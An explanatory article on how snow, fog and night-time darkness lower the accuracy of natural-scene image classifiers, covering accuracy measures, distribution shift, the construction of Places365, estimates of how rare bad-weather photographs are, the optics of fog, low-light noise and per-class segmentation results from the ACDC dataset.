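# How snow, fog and night cause errors in natural-scene classifiers, and how the errors are measured

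## Scene classifiers and changes in their input

A scene classifier is a model that assigns a whole photograph to a kind of place, such as kitchen, forest path or ski slope. Developers train these models on large collections of labelled photographs. If most of the photographs were taken in clear daylight, the model can mislabel a place in snow, fog or darkness that it labels correctly on a bright day. Researchers study these errors by changing the weather or light in test images, or by collecting real photographs taken in bad conditions, and then counting how many more labels are wrong.

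A city street might be photographed from the same spot four times: at noon in clear weather, after heavy snowfall, in thick fog, and at night under street lamps. The correct label is "street" each time, and a scene classifier has to produce it from the pixels alone, with no information about the weather or the hour. It also processes each photograph separately, so it cannot use the clear one to interpret the foggy one. The four photographs have very different pixel values, even though a person would hardly notice a difficulty in recognising the street. Snow turns dark asphalt white and covers the kerbs and lane markings, fog pulls every colour towards grey and hides all but the nearest buildings, and at night most of the frame is close to black.

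### From pixels to a label

A colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) builds up the calculation from a tiny case, a grey image of two by two pixels that shows a cat, a chicken or a dog. A linear model multiplies each of the four pixel values by a weight, adds up the products plus a constant, and so gets a score for "cat". It repeats this with other weights for "chicken" and "dog", which makes twelve weights and three constants in all. Modern image networks put many layers of arithmetic between the pixels and the scores, and often have millions of weights, but they usually finish in the same way. A function called softmax turns the scores $o_1, o_2, \dots$ into positive shares that add up to one:

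$$\hat{y}_i = \frac{\exp(o_i)}{\sum_j \exp(o_j)}$$

The model's label is the one with the largest share. Here is the street again, with invented scores and only three possible labels:

| Label | Score, daylight | Share, daylight | Score, snow | Share, snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| street | 3.0 | 0.69 | 2.0 | 0.34 |
| crosswalk | 2.0 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.15 |
| ski slope | 0.5 | 0.06 | 2.4 | 0.51 |

The model labels the scene "street" in daylight but "ski slope" in snow, after its scores change by a point or two. The shares it assigns to the labels add up to one for any image. A classifier of this kind has no "none of these" option unless someone adds one, so it labels even a photograph unlike anything in its training data.

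Training sets the weights, starting from random values. For each labelled photograph, the software computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the share that the model gives to the correct label, and then adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. With the invented figures, the loss is 0.37 for the daylight street and 1.08 for the snowy one. *Dive into Deep Learning* shows that the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is the model's share minus the true value, which is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. For the snowy street, this gives 0.34 − 1 = −0.66 for "street" and +0.51 for "ski slope", so training would raise the first score and lower the second. This correction happens only if the training set includes snowy streets. Otherwise, the model's response to snow is a by-product of what it learned from other pictures.

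To find out how good the model is, researchers run it on test images that they kept out of training, since a model could get its training images right by memorising them. The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the model's first choice is the correct label:

$$\text{top-1 accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big]$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the model's label for image $i$, $y_i$ is the correct label, and the bracket equals 1 when they agree and 0 when they don't. Top-1 accuracy ignores confidence, so the snowy street counts as one error and would still count as one if the share for "street" were 0.01. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the right label is among the model's first five choices.

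### ImageNet and image-text models

Much of the evidence on snow and fog comes from models trained on ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs that dates from 2009. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), "trained on ImageNet" typically means trained on a smaller set from the 2012 edition of a yearly competition. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that this set has 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 object classes, about 120 of which are dog breeds. The organisers collected the photographs from Flickr and other search engines, and paid online workers to confirm that each one contained the object on its label.

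Image-text models learn from captions instead of a fixed list of classes. The best known is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). One network converts an image into a list of numbers, and a second does the same for a text. Training makes the two lists more similar for real pairs and less similar for mismatched ones. To classify an image, a user writes each label into a sentence such as "A photo of a street." and picks the sentence whose list is closest to the image's. This method reached 76.2% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet (95% top-5) without using any of ImageNet's training images.

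### Distribution shift and covariate shift

Write $X$ for an image and $Y$ for its label. $P(X)$ then describes how often each sort of image turns up, and $P(Y \mid X)$ describes how likely each label is for a given image. Together they fix the joint distribution $P(X,Y)$, from which both the images and their labels come. Distribution shift means that the joint distribution differs between training and test:

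$$P_{\text{train}}(X,Y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(X,Y)$$

Covariate shift is the special case in which the images change and the labelling rule stays put:

$$P_{\text{train}}(X) \neq P_{\text{test}}(X), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(Y \mid X) = P_{\text{test}}(Y \mid X)$$

*Dive into Deep Learning* illustrates covariate shift with a model that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to label cartoons. Changes in weather and lighting are also standard examples, and *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) lists them first among the causes. When a classifier is trained on clear streets and tested on snowy ones, the distribution of input images, $P(X)$, changes, but the relation between an image and the label "street" stays the same.

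Without the second condition, the images could stay the same while every label flipped, so that all former cats now counted as dogs. No method could detect this from the images, let alone adapt to it, so the textbook concludes that robust learning is impossible without some assumption about how training and test data relate. Covariate shift is one such assumption. Under it, the correct answer for the snowy street is the same as before, so a wrong answer is the model's error.

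Real winter photographs often break the assumption that only one thing changes. A January collection from a mountain town contains more snow, and it probably also contains more ski slopes and fewer beaches. This difference in places is label shift, a change in $P(Y)$, the frequency of the labels. If accuracy is lower in January than in July, some of the gap may come from the weather and some from a harder mix of places. Editing the weather in a fixed set of photographs avoids this problem by keeping the mix of places the same, but the original labels may no longer fit the edited images.

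Shifts also vary in size. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) uses "near shift" for a slight difference in $P(X)$ and "far shift" for a large one. Relative to a set of sunny photographs, an overcast afternoon would be a near shift and an unlit road at midnight a far one. Test images at the far end are out of distribution, meaning that their kind is absent from the training data or very rare in it. Whether an image is out of distribution therefore depends on the model's training data. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched a web-scale image collection and easily found pictures with the same blur, noise and weather effects that researchers had been adding to ImageNet photographs to test models on unfamiliar images. A foggy test image may therefore be out of distribution for a model trained on ImageNet but ordinary for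 CLIP. If CLIP does better on it, the reason could be that CLIP copes well with new conditions or that its training data already included fog.

### Corruptions, semantic perturbations and adversarial noise

There are several ways to alter a test photograph, and a model's results on one kind of alteration say little by themselves about another.

A corruption is a fixed image-processing routine applied to the whole image. In a photograph of a street, it might scatter white flakes across the frame or lay a pale, cloudy pattern over it. The routine has no information about where the road or the roofs are, so the flakes appear in front of the scene and no snow settles on the ground. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied such routines, including snow, frost, fog and brightness, to ImageNet photographs to make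 the benchmark ImageNet-C. Each routine has a severity setting, which controls the strength of the effect in steps.

A semantic perturbation changes a property of an image that a person can name, such as the weather, the time of day or the background. One example is the street after a snowfall, with white roofs and a covered road. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) defines these perturbations mathematically for simple operations, such as rotation or a change of hue or lightness, and measures the size of a change by the operation's setting instead of by the pixels. Rotating a photograph by five degrees is a small change in the setting but may be a very large change in the pixels. Some semantic perturbations are also corruptions. Simulated fog, for example, is applied by a fixed routine and changes the weather in the image. "Semantic shift"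 is an unrelated term that some papers use for test images whose classes were absent from training.

Adversarial noise is a faint pattern of pixel changes that an attacker computes to make one particular classifier fail. The street would look the same to a person, in the same clear noon light, and the model might output "aquarium". Hendrycks and Dietterich set the two kinds of robustness side by side. For corruptions they average the accuracy over a set $C$ of routines $c$:

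$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[P(f(c(x)) = y)\big]$$

For adversarial noise they take the lowest accuracy that any small change $\delta$ can cause, with a limit $b$ on its size:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P(f(x+\delta) = y)$$

The first quantity is an average over conditions that a camera might meet by chance, while the second is the worst case an opponent could produce. Weather does not adapt to the classifier's weights, so the average is more relevant to the errors it causes. The average depends on which routines are included in $C$ and how often such conditions occur in practice.

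### Object labels and scene labels

ImageNet labels name an object in the picture. If the picture shows a whippet in a snowdrift, the snow is background and doesn't affect the label. Scene labels describe the whole place, so much less of the picture can safely be treated as background. *Places* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced the scene dataset Places365, illustrates the difference with the word "elevator". In ImageNet the word refers to an object, while in Places the label depends on where the observer stands, with separate categories for elevator door, elevator interior and elevator lobby.

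Some scene labels apply regardless of the weather. The Places team searched the web for category names combined with adjectives, and the 2018 journal version by Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues shows results for "misty coast" and "wintering forest path", which are labeled simply as coast and forest path in the dataset. Other labels depend on the weather. MIT CSAIL's *SUN database*, which supplied the category list that Places started from, has separate entries for "mountain" and "mountain snowy", as well as "snowfield", "ski slope" and "waterfall frozen". Adding snow to a street scene therefore preserves its label, but adding snow to a mountain scene may well change the correct label to "mountain snowy". If it does, a model that switches to that label has made no mistake.

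Scene categories overlap even in good weather. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues identified 53 pairs of categories that labellers tended to confuse, such as pond and lake, and show a series of photographs that changes gradually from field to forest with no obvious border. Therefore, although a fall in accuracy on snowy photographs of dogs is fairly easy to read as model error, interpreting the same fall on snowy landscapes requires checking which labels the model gave instead.

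### Average accuracy and weak slices

A slice is a subset of test images that share a property, for instance all those taken at night. Overall accuracy is the average of the slices weighted by their size, and small slices barely affect it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 96% of a test set shows clear daylight and the model gets 60% of those images right, while the other 4% shows snow, fog or darkness and the model gets 30% right:

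$$0.96 \times 60\% + 0.04 \times 30\% = 57.6\% + 1.2\% = 58.8\%$$

The model is 60% accurate in good conditions and 30% accurate in snow, fog or darkness, but only 4% of the test images show these bad conditions, so the weakness lowers its overall accuracy by just 1.2 points. Even if the model got all of those images wrong, its overall accuracy would still be 57.6%. Someone comparing two models on this test set could easily pick the one that fails in winter because it is two or three points more accurate in the sun. In a place where 40% of the photographs show bad conditions, the original model's overall accuracy would drop to 48%, assuming its accuracy in each condition stayed the same.

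Accuracy is also harder to measure precisely on small slices, because its statistical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images. If the invented test set holds 10,000 photographs, the 58.8% is uncertain by about one percentage point either way. The bad-weather slice has 400 photographs, so its 30% is uncertain by about 4.5 points, and separate figures for snow, fog and night would be even less certain.

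Accuracy can differ greatly between slices. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) used a CLIP-type model to label 289 pictures of military vehicles cropped from three videos filmed in Ukraine. Accuracy was 81% and 88% on two of the videos and 45% on the third, and they link the gap to video quality. The model labelled objects rather than scenes, and the slices were obvious from the start because each video formed its own slice.

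Usually nobody has recorded the weather or the light in each test image, so researchers have to find the slices before they can score them. Alblas and colleagues tried to automate the search. They used CLIP to convert each test image into a list of numbers, then subtracted the average for the image's class so that the remainder would reflect the surroundings more than the object. They then grouped similar images and had a language model describe each group in five words. On photographs of dogs, the method picked out artificial disturbances that the researchers had added from a set that included snow, rain and motion blur. On the military images, the descriptions of different groups overlapped, and the researchers do not yet consider the results good enough for fully automated checking.

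## How Places365 was built and what is known of its weather and lighting

Places365 is a set of about 1.8 million training photographs in 365 scene categories. Researchers at MIT and the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya selected it from a larger collection called Places, which they had gathered from the web. How much snow, fog and darkness the photographs show depends on what the researchers searched for and which results they kept.

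### From a word list to ten million photographs

Places took its category list from the SUN database. To build that list, the SUN team selected 70,000 terms for places from WordNet, a large dictionary database, choosing words that could complete a sentence such as "I am in a place". After merging synonyms and separating cases such as the inside and outside of a church, the team had about 900 categories.

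Zhou and colleagues searched Google Images, Bing Images and Flickr for these names, combined with 696 common English adjectives such as "messy", "sunny" and "desolate". They added the adjectives to get more varied pictures. The searches produced about 60 million colour images of at least 200 by 200 pixels.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, checked the results. A worker read the definition of one category, such as cliff, looked at some examples, and answered yes or no for a batch of 750 photographs. The default answer was no, because the team expected more than half of the downloads to be wrong. Each batch also included 60 photographs with known answers, and the team kept a batch only if the worker got at least 90% of these right. In a second round the default was yes, and workers rejected another 25.4% of the photographs, which left 7,076,580 in 476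 categories. The workers judged only whether a picture showed the named place, so their answers don't record the weather, the light, or whether the picture matched its adjective.

Some categories were still short of examples, since the web has far more pictures of bedrooms than of caves. The other 53 million downloads included usable examples, such as bedrooms that had turned up in a search for living rooms. To find them, the team trained AlexNet, an early image network, on 1,000 photographs from each of 413 categories. Its accuracy was only 32%, but for the small categories the team took only the photographs that AlexNet matched to the category with a confidence score above 0.8, and workers also checked these. This round added about 3 million photographs. It may also have made the collection a little more uniform, because AlexNet would rarely have given a foggy street such a high score if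 the first seven million photographs were mostly taken in clear daylight. The paper does not test this.

Finally, the team merged 46 pairs of near-synonyms, such as "ski lodge" and "ski resort". For the 53 pairs of easily confused categories, workers chose between the two names or rejected both. The finished collection has 10,624,928 photographs in 434 categories.

Places365 uses the 365 categories with more than 4,000 photographs each. The standard version has 1,803,460 training images, with between 3,068 and 5,000 per category. Each category also has 50 validation images (18,250 in all) and 900 test images (328,500 in all). A larger version has the same validation and test sets but 8 million training images.

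### Baseline accuracy and label problems

Zhou and colleagues trained four convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the whole image. They averaged each network's output over ten crops of every test photograph. ResNet started from weights trained on ImageNet, while the others started from scratch.

| Network | Top-1 accuracy, test set | Top-5 accuracy, test set |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 53.31% | 82.75% |
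| GoogLeNet | 53.59% | 84.01% |
| VGG | 55.19% | 85.01% |
| ResNet | 54.65% | 85.07% |

The first choice is wrong for nearly half of the photographs, although the correct label is usually among the first five. The team describes two kinds of error by VGG. Some photographs show people doing something untypical of the place. For example, VGG labelled a group photo at a construction site "martial arts gym" and a junkyard with campers in it "campsite". Other photographs combine parts of several scenes, so one label cannot cover them. A picture whose correct label is "lagoon" seems to be one of these, as VGG's first three choices were "balcony interior", "beach house" and "boardwalk", all with shares below 0.14. The team concludes that top-1 accuracy may be ill-defined for many scene categories, because observers would name the same place differently.

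Later users found problems with the labels. Chen, Sahdev and colleagues (2019), in *Scene Classification in Indoor Environments for Robots using Context Based Word Embeddings*, list pairs of categories that are practically the same place, including bedroom and dorm room, lecture room and classroom, and pharmacy and drugstore. They also report that many photographs have the wrong label, but give no count. To build a classifier that a robot could use indoors, they merged the overlapping categories, dropped the outdoor ones and trained new networks for particular surroundings. On Places365 validation images of 24 kinds of school scene, the original ResNet had an accuracy of 51% and the new network 74%. They attribute the new network's 90% accuracy on their own test photographs to cleaner labels and a wide-angle camera.

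Much of the gain from 51% to 74% probably comes from choosing among 24 labels instead of 365, so these figures don't measure how many labels in Places365 are wrong, but they do show that the baseline error depends heavily on the labels. A Places365 classifier that mislabels a snowy street might have mislabelled the same street without snow, so a test of the effect of snow has to compare results for the same street in both conditions.

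### How common are snow, fog and night?

Nobody seems to have published a count of the photographs in Places365 by weather or time of day. Zhou and colleagues give none, but they measured diversity. They showed workers pairs of photographs of the same kind of place, one pair each from Places, ImageNet and SUN, and asked which pair looked most alike. Workers chose the Places pair in 17% of trials, the ImageNet pair in 33% and the SUN pair in 50%. Subtracting each share from one gives diversity scores of 0.83, 0.67 and 0.50. However, two bedrooms or two streets can look different because of the viewpoint, furniture or architecture, so Places could score well even if very few of its photographs showed fog.

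Places365 contains some images of bad weather, which come from the adjective searches and from the categories defined by snow or ice. The closest evidence of how many there are comes from other datasets.

Loh and Chan (2018), in *Getting to Know Low-light Images with The Exclusively Dark Dataset*, estimated the number of low-light images in three standard object datasets. They found 450 in ImageNet (0.03%), 565 in Microsoft COCO (0.23%) and 353 in PASCAL VOC (1.34%). They define low light broadly, including twilight, dim rooms and objects in deep shadow, so the share taken at night should be lower. They call all the counts approximate, and the ImageNet figure may well be an undercount, since the shares differ by a factor of more than forty, which is odd for three collections of everyday objects. They estimate that 38 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's 2012 validation set are in low light.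 If a model got half of those right, its accuracy in low light would be uncertain by about 16 points either way.

*FOCUS* (2021), a set of about 21,000 photographs of animals and vehicles in common and uncommon settings, has a higher share of night images. Its tags for weather and time of day add up to 18,403 images by day and 1,042 by night, so 5.4% of the images with either tag were taken at night. Fog appears in 575 images and rain in 182. These shares are probably higher than in an ordinary collection because the set is meant to cover uncommon settings.

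For web-scale data the evidence is indirect. Digital cameras store their settings in the image file, and Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025), in *SNAP*, extracted them from 13 datasets, including ImageNet, COCO and the large captioned collections LAION400M and COYO. The settings can be combined into an exposure value, which is usually defined as

$$\mathrm{EV} = \log_2\frac{N^2}{t} - \log_2\frac{\mathrm{ISO}}{100}$$

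where $N$ is the aperture number, $t$ is the exposure time in seconds and ISO is the sensor's sensitivity. A daylight setting of f/8, 1/125 second and ISO 100 gives about 13. A setting for a dim room or a street at night, such as f/2.8, 1/30 second and ISO 1600, gives about 4. Each step is a factor of two, so the second setting suits a scene with about 500 times less light.

Cameras chose the exposure automatically for 50 to 80% of the images, so the settings mostly follow the available light. Kotseruba and Tsotsos conclude that most of the images come from well-lit indoor and outdoor spaces. However, only 3.3% of the roughly 1.3 billion images had data for all three settings (1.4% in LAION400M), and photographs that keep this information when posted online may not be typical. Exposure values also don't indicate snow or fog.

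Lin, Hu and Jiao (2025), in *What Time Tells Us?*, assembled 130,906 timestamped social-media photographs and checked suspicious timestamps by hand. Far more of the photographs were taken by day than at night. The researchers retrained two older models that estimate the hour from a picture, and both almost never predicted an hour between 1 and 5 a.m., which had few training photographs.

The most useful count of weather in photographs is by Chu, Zheng and Ding (2017), in *Camera as Weather Sensor*. They matched 183,798 geotagged photographs from across Europe with weather records, then corrected the weather types by hand. They counted 70,501 sunny photographs and 357 foggy ones, or about 200 to 1. They put another 64,657 photographs with unclear weather into a class called "others", and some of these may also show bad weather.

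| Dataset | Condition | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (objects) | low light | 450 | 0.03% |
| COCO (objects) | low light | 565 | 0.23% |
| PASCAL VOC (objects) | low light | 353 | 1.34% |
| FOCUS (objects) | night | 1,042 | 5.4% of images tagged day or night |
| FOCUS (objects) | fog | 575 | about 3% |
| Chu and colleagues (geotagged photographs) | snow | 1,252 | 0.68% |
| Chu and colleagues (geotagged photographs) | rain | 1,369 | 0.74% |
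| Chu and colleagues (geotagged photographs) | fog | 357 | 0.19% |

Flickr tags point to a similar figure for snow. Wang, Korayem and Crandall (2013), in *Observing the natural world with Flickr*, started with about 100 million geotagged photographs of North America. Among those taken before 2009, about 500,000 had a tag such as "snow" or "snowy" in one of eleven languages. That is at least 0.5%, not counting snowy pictures that people did not tag.

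If Places365 had the same shares as the European photographs, a category with 5,000 training images would include about 34 with snow and 10 with fog. The entire validation set would have about 35 foggy images, spread over hundreds of categories. These numbers are rough guesses, because the adjective searches and the snow categories could make the true numbers several times higher, while the many indoor categories lower them. Counting by hand would take fairly little work, since a random sample of 5,000 photographs would measure a share of 1% to within about 0.3 percentage points.

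### How web photographs become skewed

Web datasets contain only photographs that people took and put online, so their contents depend on where people are and what they like to show. Wang and colleagues note that geotagged Flickr photographs are concentrated in cities and tourist spots, so a random sample has few from the countryside. Lin and colleagues attribute the shortage of night pictures to what people share on social media.

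The choice of source affects brightness as well. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, trained a network to identify which of three large collections an image came from. The network was right 82% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When they replaced each image with its average colour, accuracy was still 48.5%, mostly because images from YFCC, a Flickr collection, are much darker than the rest. YFCC also has more outdoor and natural scenes. Its darkness is not necessarily due to night scenes, because DataComp, one of the other collections, is full of digital graphics, which may be brighter than photographs.

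Search engines also affect which photographs are collected. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) uses the term "availability bias" for collecting whatever is most convenient, and warns that the top search results may not represent the whole class. Adding a weather word to the search helps only partly. *Weather Classification* (2018) describes an attempt to find 1,100 photographs each of fog and rain. Fog was relatively easy to find, although the search needed synonyms, other languages and the names of foggy towns. Many of the results for "rainy" showed raindrops on glass or indoor activities for a rainy day. The adjective searches for Places probably had the same problem. A worker would have rejected a close-up of a wet window as a picture of a street, but would have accepted a cosy interior from a search for "rainy coffee shop" as a coffee shop.

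Some conditions are also rare. *Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data for Semantic Dense Foggy Scene Understanding* (2018) reports that most large datasets of road images, such as KITTI, Cityscapes and Mapillary Vistas, have few or no foggy scenes. It attributes this partly to the rarity of fog and partly to the difficulty of annotating foggy images (marking what each part of the picture shows). The researchers collected 3,808 foggy images of Zurich, but their annotated test set for dense fog has only 16 images.

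### Places in the Wild

Photographing places directly avoids relying on uploaders and search engines. Greene (2026) released 67,574 such photographs from 810 locations in June 2026 as *Places in the Wild*. Greene started with the Places365 categories and removed 10 as dangerous (e.g. volcano), 20 for privacy or security reasons (e.g. operating room) and 35 as out of reach from New York City (e.g. glacier). Greene also merged similar categories, added some from SUN and from lab members, and dropped a few for which no location could be found. The final list had 260 categories, with about three locations each.

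At each location the photographers set a camera on a tripod at a height of about 128 cm and turned it through a full circle, taking a picture every five degrees. They took another 12 pictures at angles from straight down to straight up. Most locations have 84 overlapping views, so the number of independent scenes is closer to the number of locations (810) than to the number of pictures (67,574). Of the locations, 394 are indoors, 235 are urban and 181 are natural.

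Greene used CLIP to label every view and measured how much the labels varied within a location by their entropy, $H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of views with label $i$. The average for outdoor categories was 2.36 bits, about the same as for five equally common labels. The weather presumably changed little during a sweep, so turning the camera was enough to change the label. People who upload a picture of a street have usually pointed the camera at the street, so a classifier trained on their pictures gets few examples of views in other directions.

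The collection is less useful for studying weather and darkness. Greene chose locations to vary in architecture, lighting and occupancy, but the paper describes no labels for weather or time of day. The camera settings show a bias towards good light: 73% of the photographs have an ISO between 100 and 400, and 90% have a shutter speed faster than 1/60 second. The files come with full camera metadata, which normally includes the date and time, so users may be able to pick out the evening pictures. They would have to judge snow and fog by eye. The protocol does not include return visits, so the dataset has no pairs of photographs showing the same place in clear and bad weather.

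## How snow, fog and darkness lead to a wrong label

Bad weather and darkness cause wrong labels in two ways. They remove evidence for the right label, as when fog hides the buildings along a street, and they add evidence for a wrong one, as when snow makes the street look like a ski slope. Both effects appear in the invented scores given earlier for the snowy street, where "street" and "crosswalk" lost points and "ski slope" gained some. "Street" would still have won with a share of 0.60 if only the losses had occurred, or 0.52 if only "ski slope" had gained. The label changes in this example only when both happen, so a test that hides things without adding wintry cues could miss errors that real snow causes.

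### Fog and the loss of contrast

Fog consists of tiny water droplets that scatter light. They deflect part of the light from a building before it reaches the camera, and they scatter daylight from all around into the lens. The standard optical model of fog, which Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, use to add fog to clear photographs, treats each pixel as a mixture of the two:

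$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = \exp(-\beta d)$$

Here $I$ is the brightness of the pixel in the foggy photograph and $J$ is its brightness in clear air, both on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). $A$ is the atmospheric light, the brightness of fog so deep that nothing behind it shows through. The transmission $t$ is the share of the surface's light that reaches the camera. It depends on the distance $d$ in metres and on the attenuation coefficient $\beta$, which is larger in thicker fog. In a colour image, the same calculation applies to each of the red, green and blue channels.

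Visibility is the distance at which $t$ falls to 0.05, about $3/\beta$. Fog means a visibility below one kilometre, so $\beta$ is at least 0.003 per metre. A $\beta$ of 0.03 per metre gives a visibility of about 100 metres.

Suppose a dark door of brightness 0.2 is set in a wall of brightness 0.4, 50 metres away in fog with $\beta = 0.03$ and $A = 0.8$. The transmission is $\exp(-1.5) = 0.223$, and the two surfaces come out as

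$$0.2 \times 0.223 + 0.8 \times 0.777 \approx 0.67, \qquad 0.4 \times 0.223 + 0.8 \times 0.777 \approx 0.71$$

Both surfaces are now pale grey, and the contrast between them has fallen from 0.20 to about 0.045. Subtracting one intensity from the other cancels the atmospheric light, leaving $I_1 - I_2 = (J_1 - J_2)\,t$, so every pair of surfaces at this distance loses the same proportion of its contrast.

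| Distance | Transmission | Door | Wall | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any, clear air | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.200 |
| 10 m | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.148 |
| 50 m | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.045 |
| 100 m | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.010 |

Most image files store 256 levels of brightness, so at 100 metres the door and the wall differ by two or three levels. If the model is correct, fog would hide a skyline or a mountain range almost entirely from a scene classifier, while a narrow alley would look nearly normal.

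In principle software can reverse the calculation, since $J = A + (I - A)/t$. But dividing by $t$ also multiplies any noise in the photograph, by 4.5 at 50 metres and by 20 at 100 metres. Sakaridis and colleagues tried three methods of removing fog on 101 real photographs of foggy roads. The task was semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel as road, car, sky and so on. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), calculated separately for each class:

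$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels correctly given the class}}{\text{pixels given the class by the network, the annotators or both}}$$

A network trained on clear city streets had a mean IoU of 34.9% on the foggy photographs. After fog removal, it scored 34.7%, 29.9% or 29.3%, depending on the method. Fog removal increased the contrast but did not improve this network's score, possibly because the processing amplified noise and added artefacts.

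The researchers also added fog of five densities to clear photographs, with visibility ranging from about 600 metres down to 50. The network's score dropped quickly as the fog thickened. Retraining on synthetic fog helped at all distances, and it helped most beyond 50 metres, which fits the model.

The formula assumes that the fog is uniform and that the atmospheric light is the same everywhere, which is generally true only by day. It also leaves hard shadows in place, so fog added to a sunny photograph looks wrong. The researchers used only photographs with an overcast sky for their best synthetic images. ImageNet-C's fog routine doesn't use distance.

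### Darkness: noise, colour and lamps

Light reaches a sensor as separate photons, and their number varies at random. If a pixel collects $N$ photons on average, the count varies by about $\sqrt{N}$, so the noise relative to the signal is $1/\sqrt{N}$. If a grey wall in daylight, at ISO 100, gives each pixel 10,000 photons, the noise is 1%. At ISO 1600, a plausible setting for a street at night, the camera amplifies the signal 16 times as much, so the same grey in the picture comes from 625 photons and the noise is 4%. A doorway 25 times darker than the wall then gives 25 photons per pixel, with noise of 20%. The electronics add more noise. A brick texture whose light and dark parts differ by 10% would be easy to see on the wall, but in the doorway that difference would be smaller than the noise in each pixel.

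Colour is also less accurate in low light, because the camera works it out by comparing red, green and blue signals that are each noisy. Most cameras smooth the image to hide the resulting speckles, which also removes fine texture. The light itself may lack some colours. Old sodium street lamps emit almost only yellow light, so green leaves and red brick under them differ only in brightness.

Headlights, lit windows and signs are often the brightest objects in a night image, and they also add halos and reflections on wet asphalt. The sky, usually the brightest region by day, may be the darkest at night. A network that learned to recognise sky partly by its brightness would then be less likely to give the right answer. Many networks also rescale their internal values using statistics stored during training, and the change in average brightness may make those statistics a poor fit.

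La Place, Khan and Borji (2017), in *Segmenting Sky Pixels in Images*, measured how labelling errors varied with time of day and weather, using pictures from 45 fixed outdoor cameras. Their network labelled each pixel as sky or not sky. Each camera had a single correct sky outline for all its pictures, so the correct labels stayed the same after dark. They trained the network on pictures from all hours and tested it on cameras not used in training. It mislabelled 2.4% to 3.0% of pixels between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m., and 6.4% to 8.3% between 11 p.m. and 2 a.m. The error was 3.6% in clear weather, 4.2% in snow and 6.8% in fog.

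They also added artificial noise to 650 of the pictures. The error rose from 5.1% to 5.7% with Poisson noise, which comes from counting photons, and to 7.6% with Gaussian noise. The increase from Poisson noise is much smaller than the difference in error between noon and midnight. This suggests that photon noise is a minor part of the problem for sky, although the effect depends on how strong the noise is. Sky is also a large region that a network can find without fine detail.

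### Snow in the air and on the ground

A falling snowflake hides whatever is behind it, and it hides more of the scene the closer it is to the lens. A flake 5 mm wide at half a metre covers as much of the picture as a metre-wide road sign at 100 metres. Distant flakes are too small to see separately and merge into a pale veil, which reduces contrast much as fog does.

Ten centimetres of snow hides the different colours and textures of asphalt, grass, gravel and paving under a smooth white surface. Fresh snow reflects 80 to 90% of light and asphalt perhaps 10%, so the ground can change from one of the darkest parts of the picture to one as bright as the sky. The camera often shortens the exposure as a result, which darkens everything that isn't snow. Light from lane markings under the snow doesn't reach the camera, so no processing can recover them, and a network can only infer them from the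 surroundings, for example from parked cars.

People have the same difficulty when they label driving photographs. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) is a dataset of 4,006 photographs of Swiss roads, about 1,000 each in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. Annotators first labelled only the pixels they were sure of, leaving about 15% unlabelled. After looking at a clear daytime photograph of the same spot and at the original video, they could label about half of those. In one snowy picture, they could identify an area at the lower right as road only with the help of the clear photograph.

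### Which classes each condition damages

ACDC is useful for comparing the conditions because it reports a separate score for each of 19 classes. The scores show which parts of a street become hard to recognise. They don't directly measure how often a scene classifier would mislabel the whole street, because ACDC uses road images labelled pixel by pixel.

Sakaridis and colleagues tested two versions of DeepLabv3+, a widely used segmentation network. One was trained only on Cityscapes, a set of images of European city streets in clear daytime weather. For the other, they trained a separate copy for each condition, using 400 ACDC photographs of that condition. The table gives the IoU of both versions in per cent, with the Cityscapes version on the left of each arrow. "Terrain" means grass, soil and similar ground.

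| Class | Fog | Night | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| road | 82.3 → 93.8 | 73.0 → 94.7 | 73.9 → 91.9 |
| sidewalk | 57.6 → 77.4 | 20.8 → 75.9 | 32.6 → 70.9 |
| terrain | 44.1 → 74.6 | 16.1 → 30.3 | 4.1 → 47.0 |
| building | 61.5 → 88.8 | 50.4 → 85.0 | 71.3 → 90.1 |
| vegetation | 76.0 → 87.7 | 42.9 → 76.1 | 77.8 → 92.0 |
| sky | 90.0 → 98.2 | 6.6 → 84.2 | 87.0 → 97.6 |
| person | 9.6 → 53.5 | 19.2 → 67.4 | 25.1 → 78.2 |
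| bicycle | 37.5 → 40.1 | 13.7 → 49.8 | 31.2 → 69.4 |
| mean of all 19 classes | 45.7 → 68.7 | 25.0 → 59.2 | 42.0 → 70.5 |

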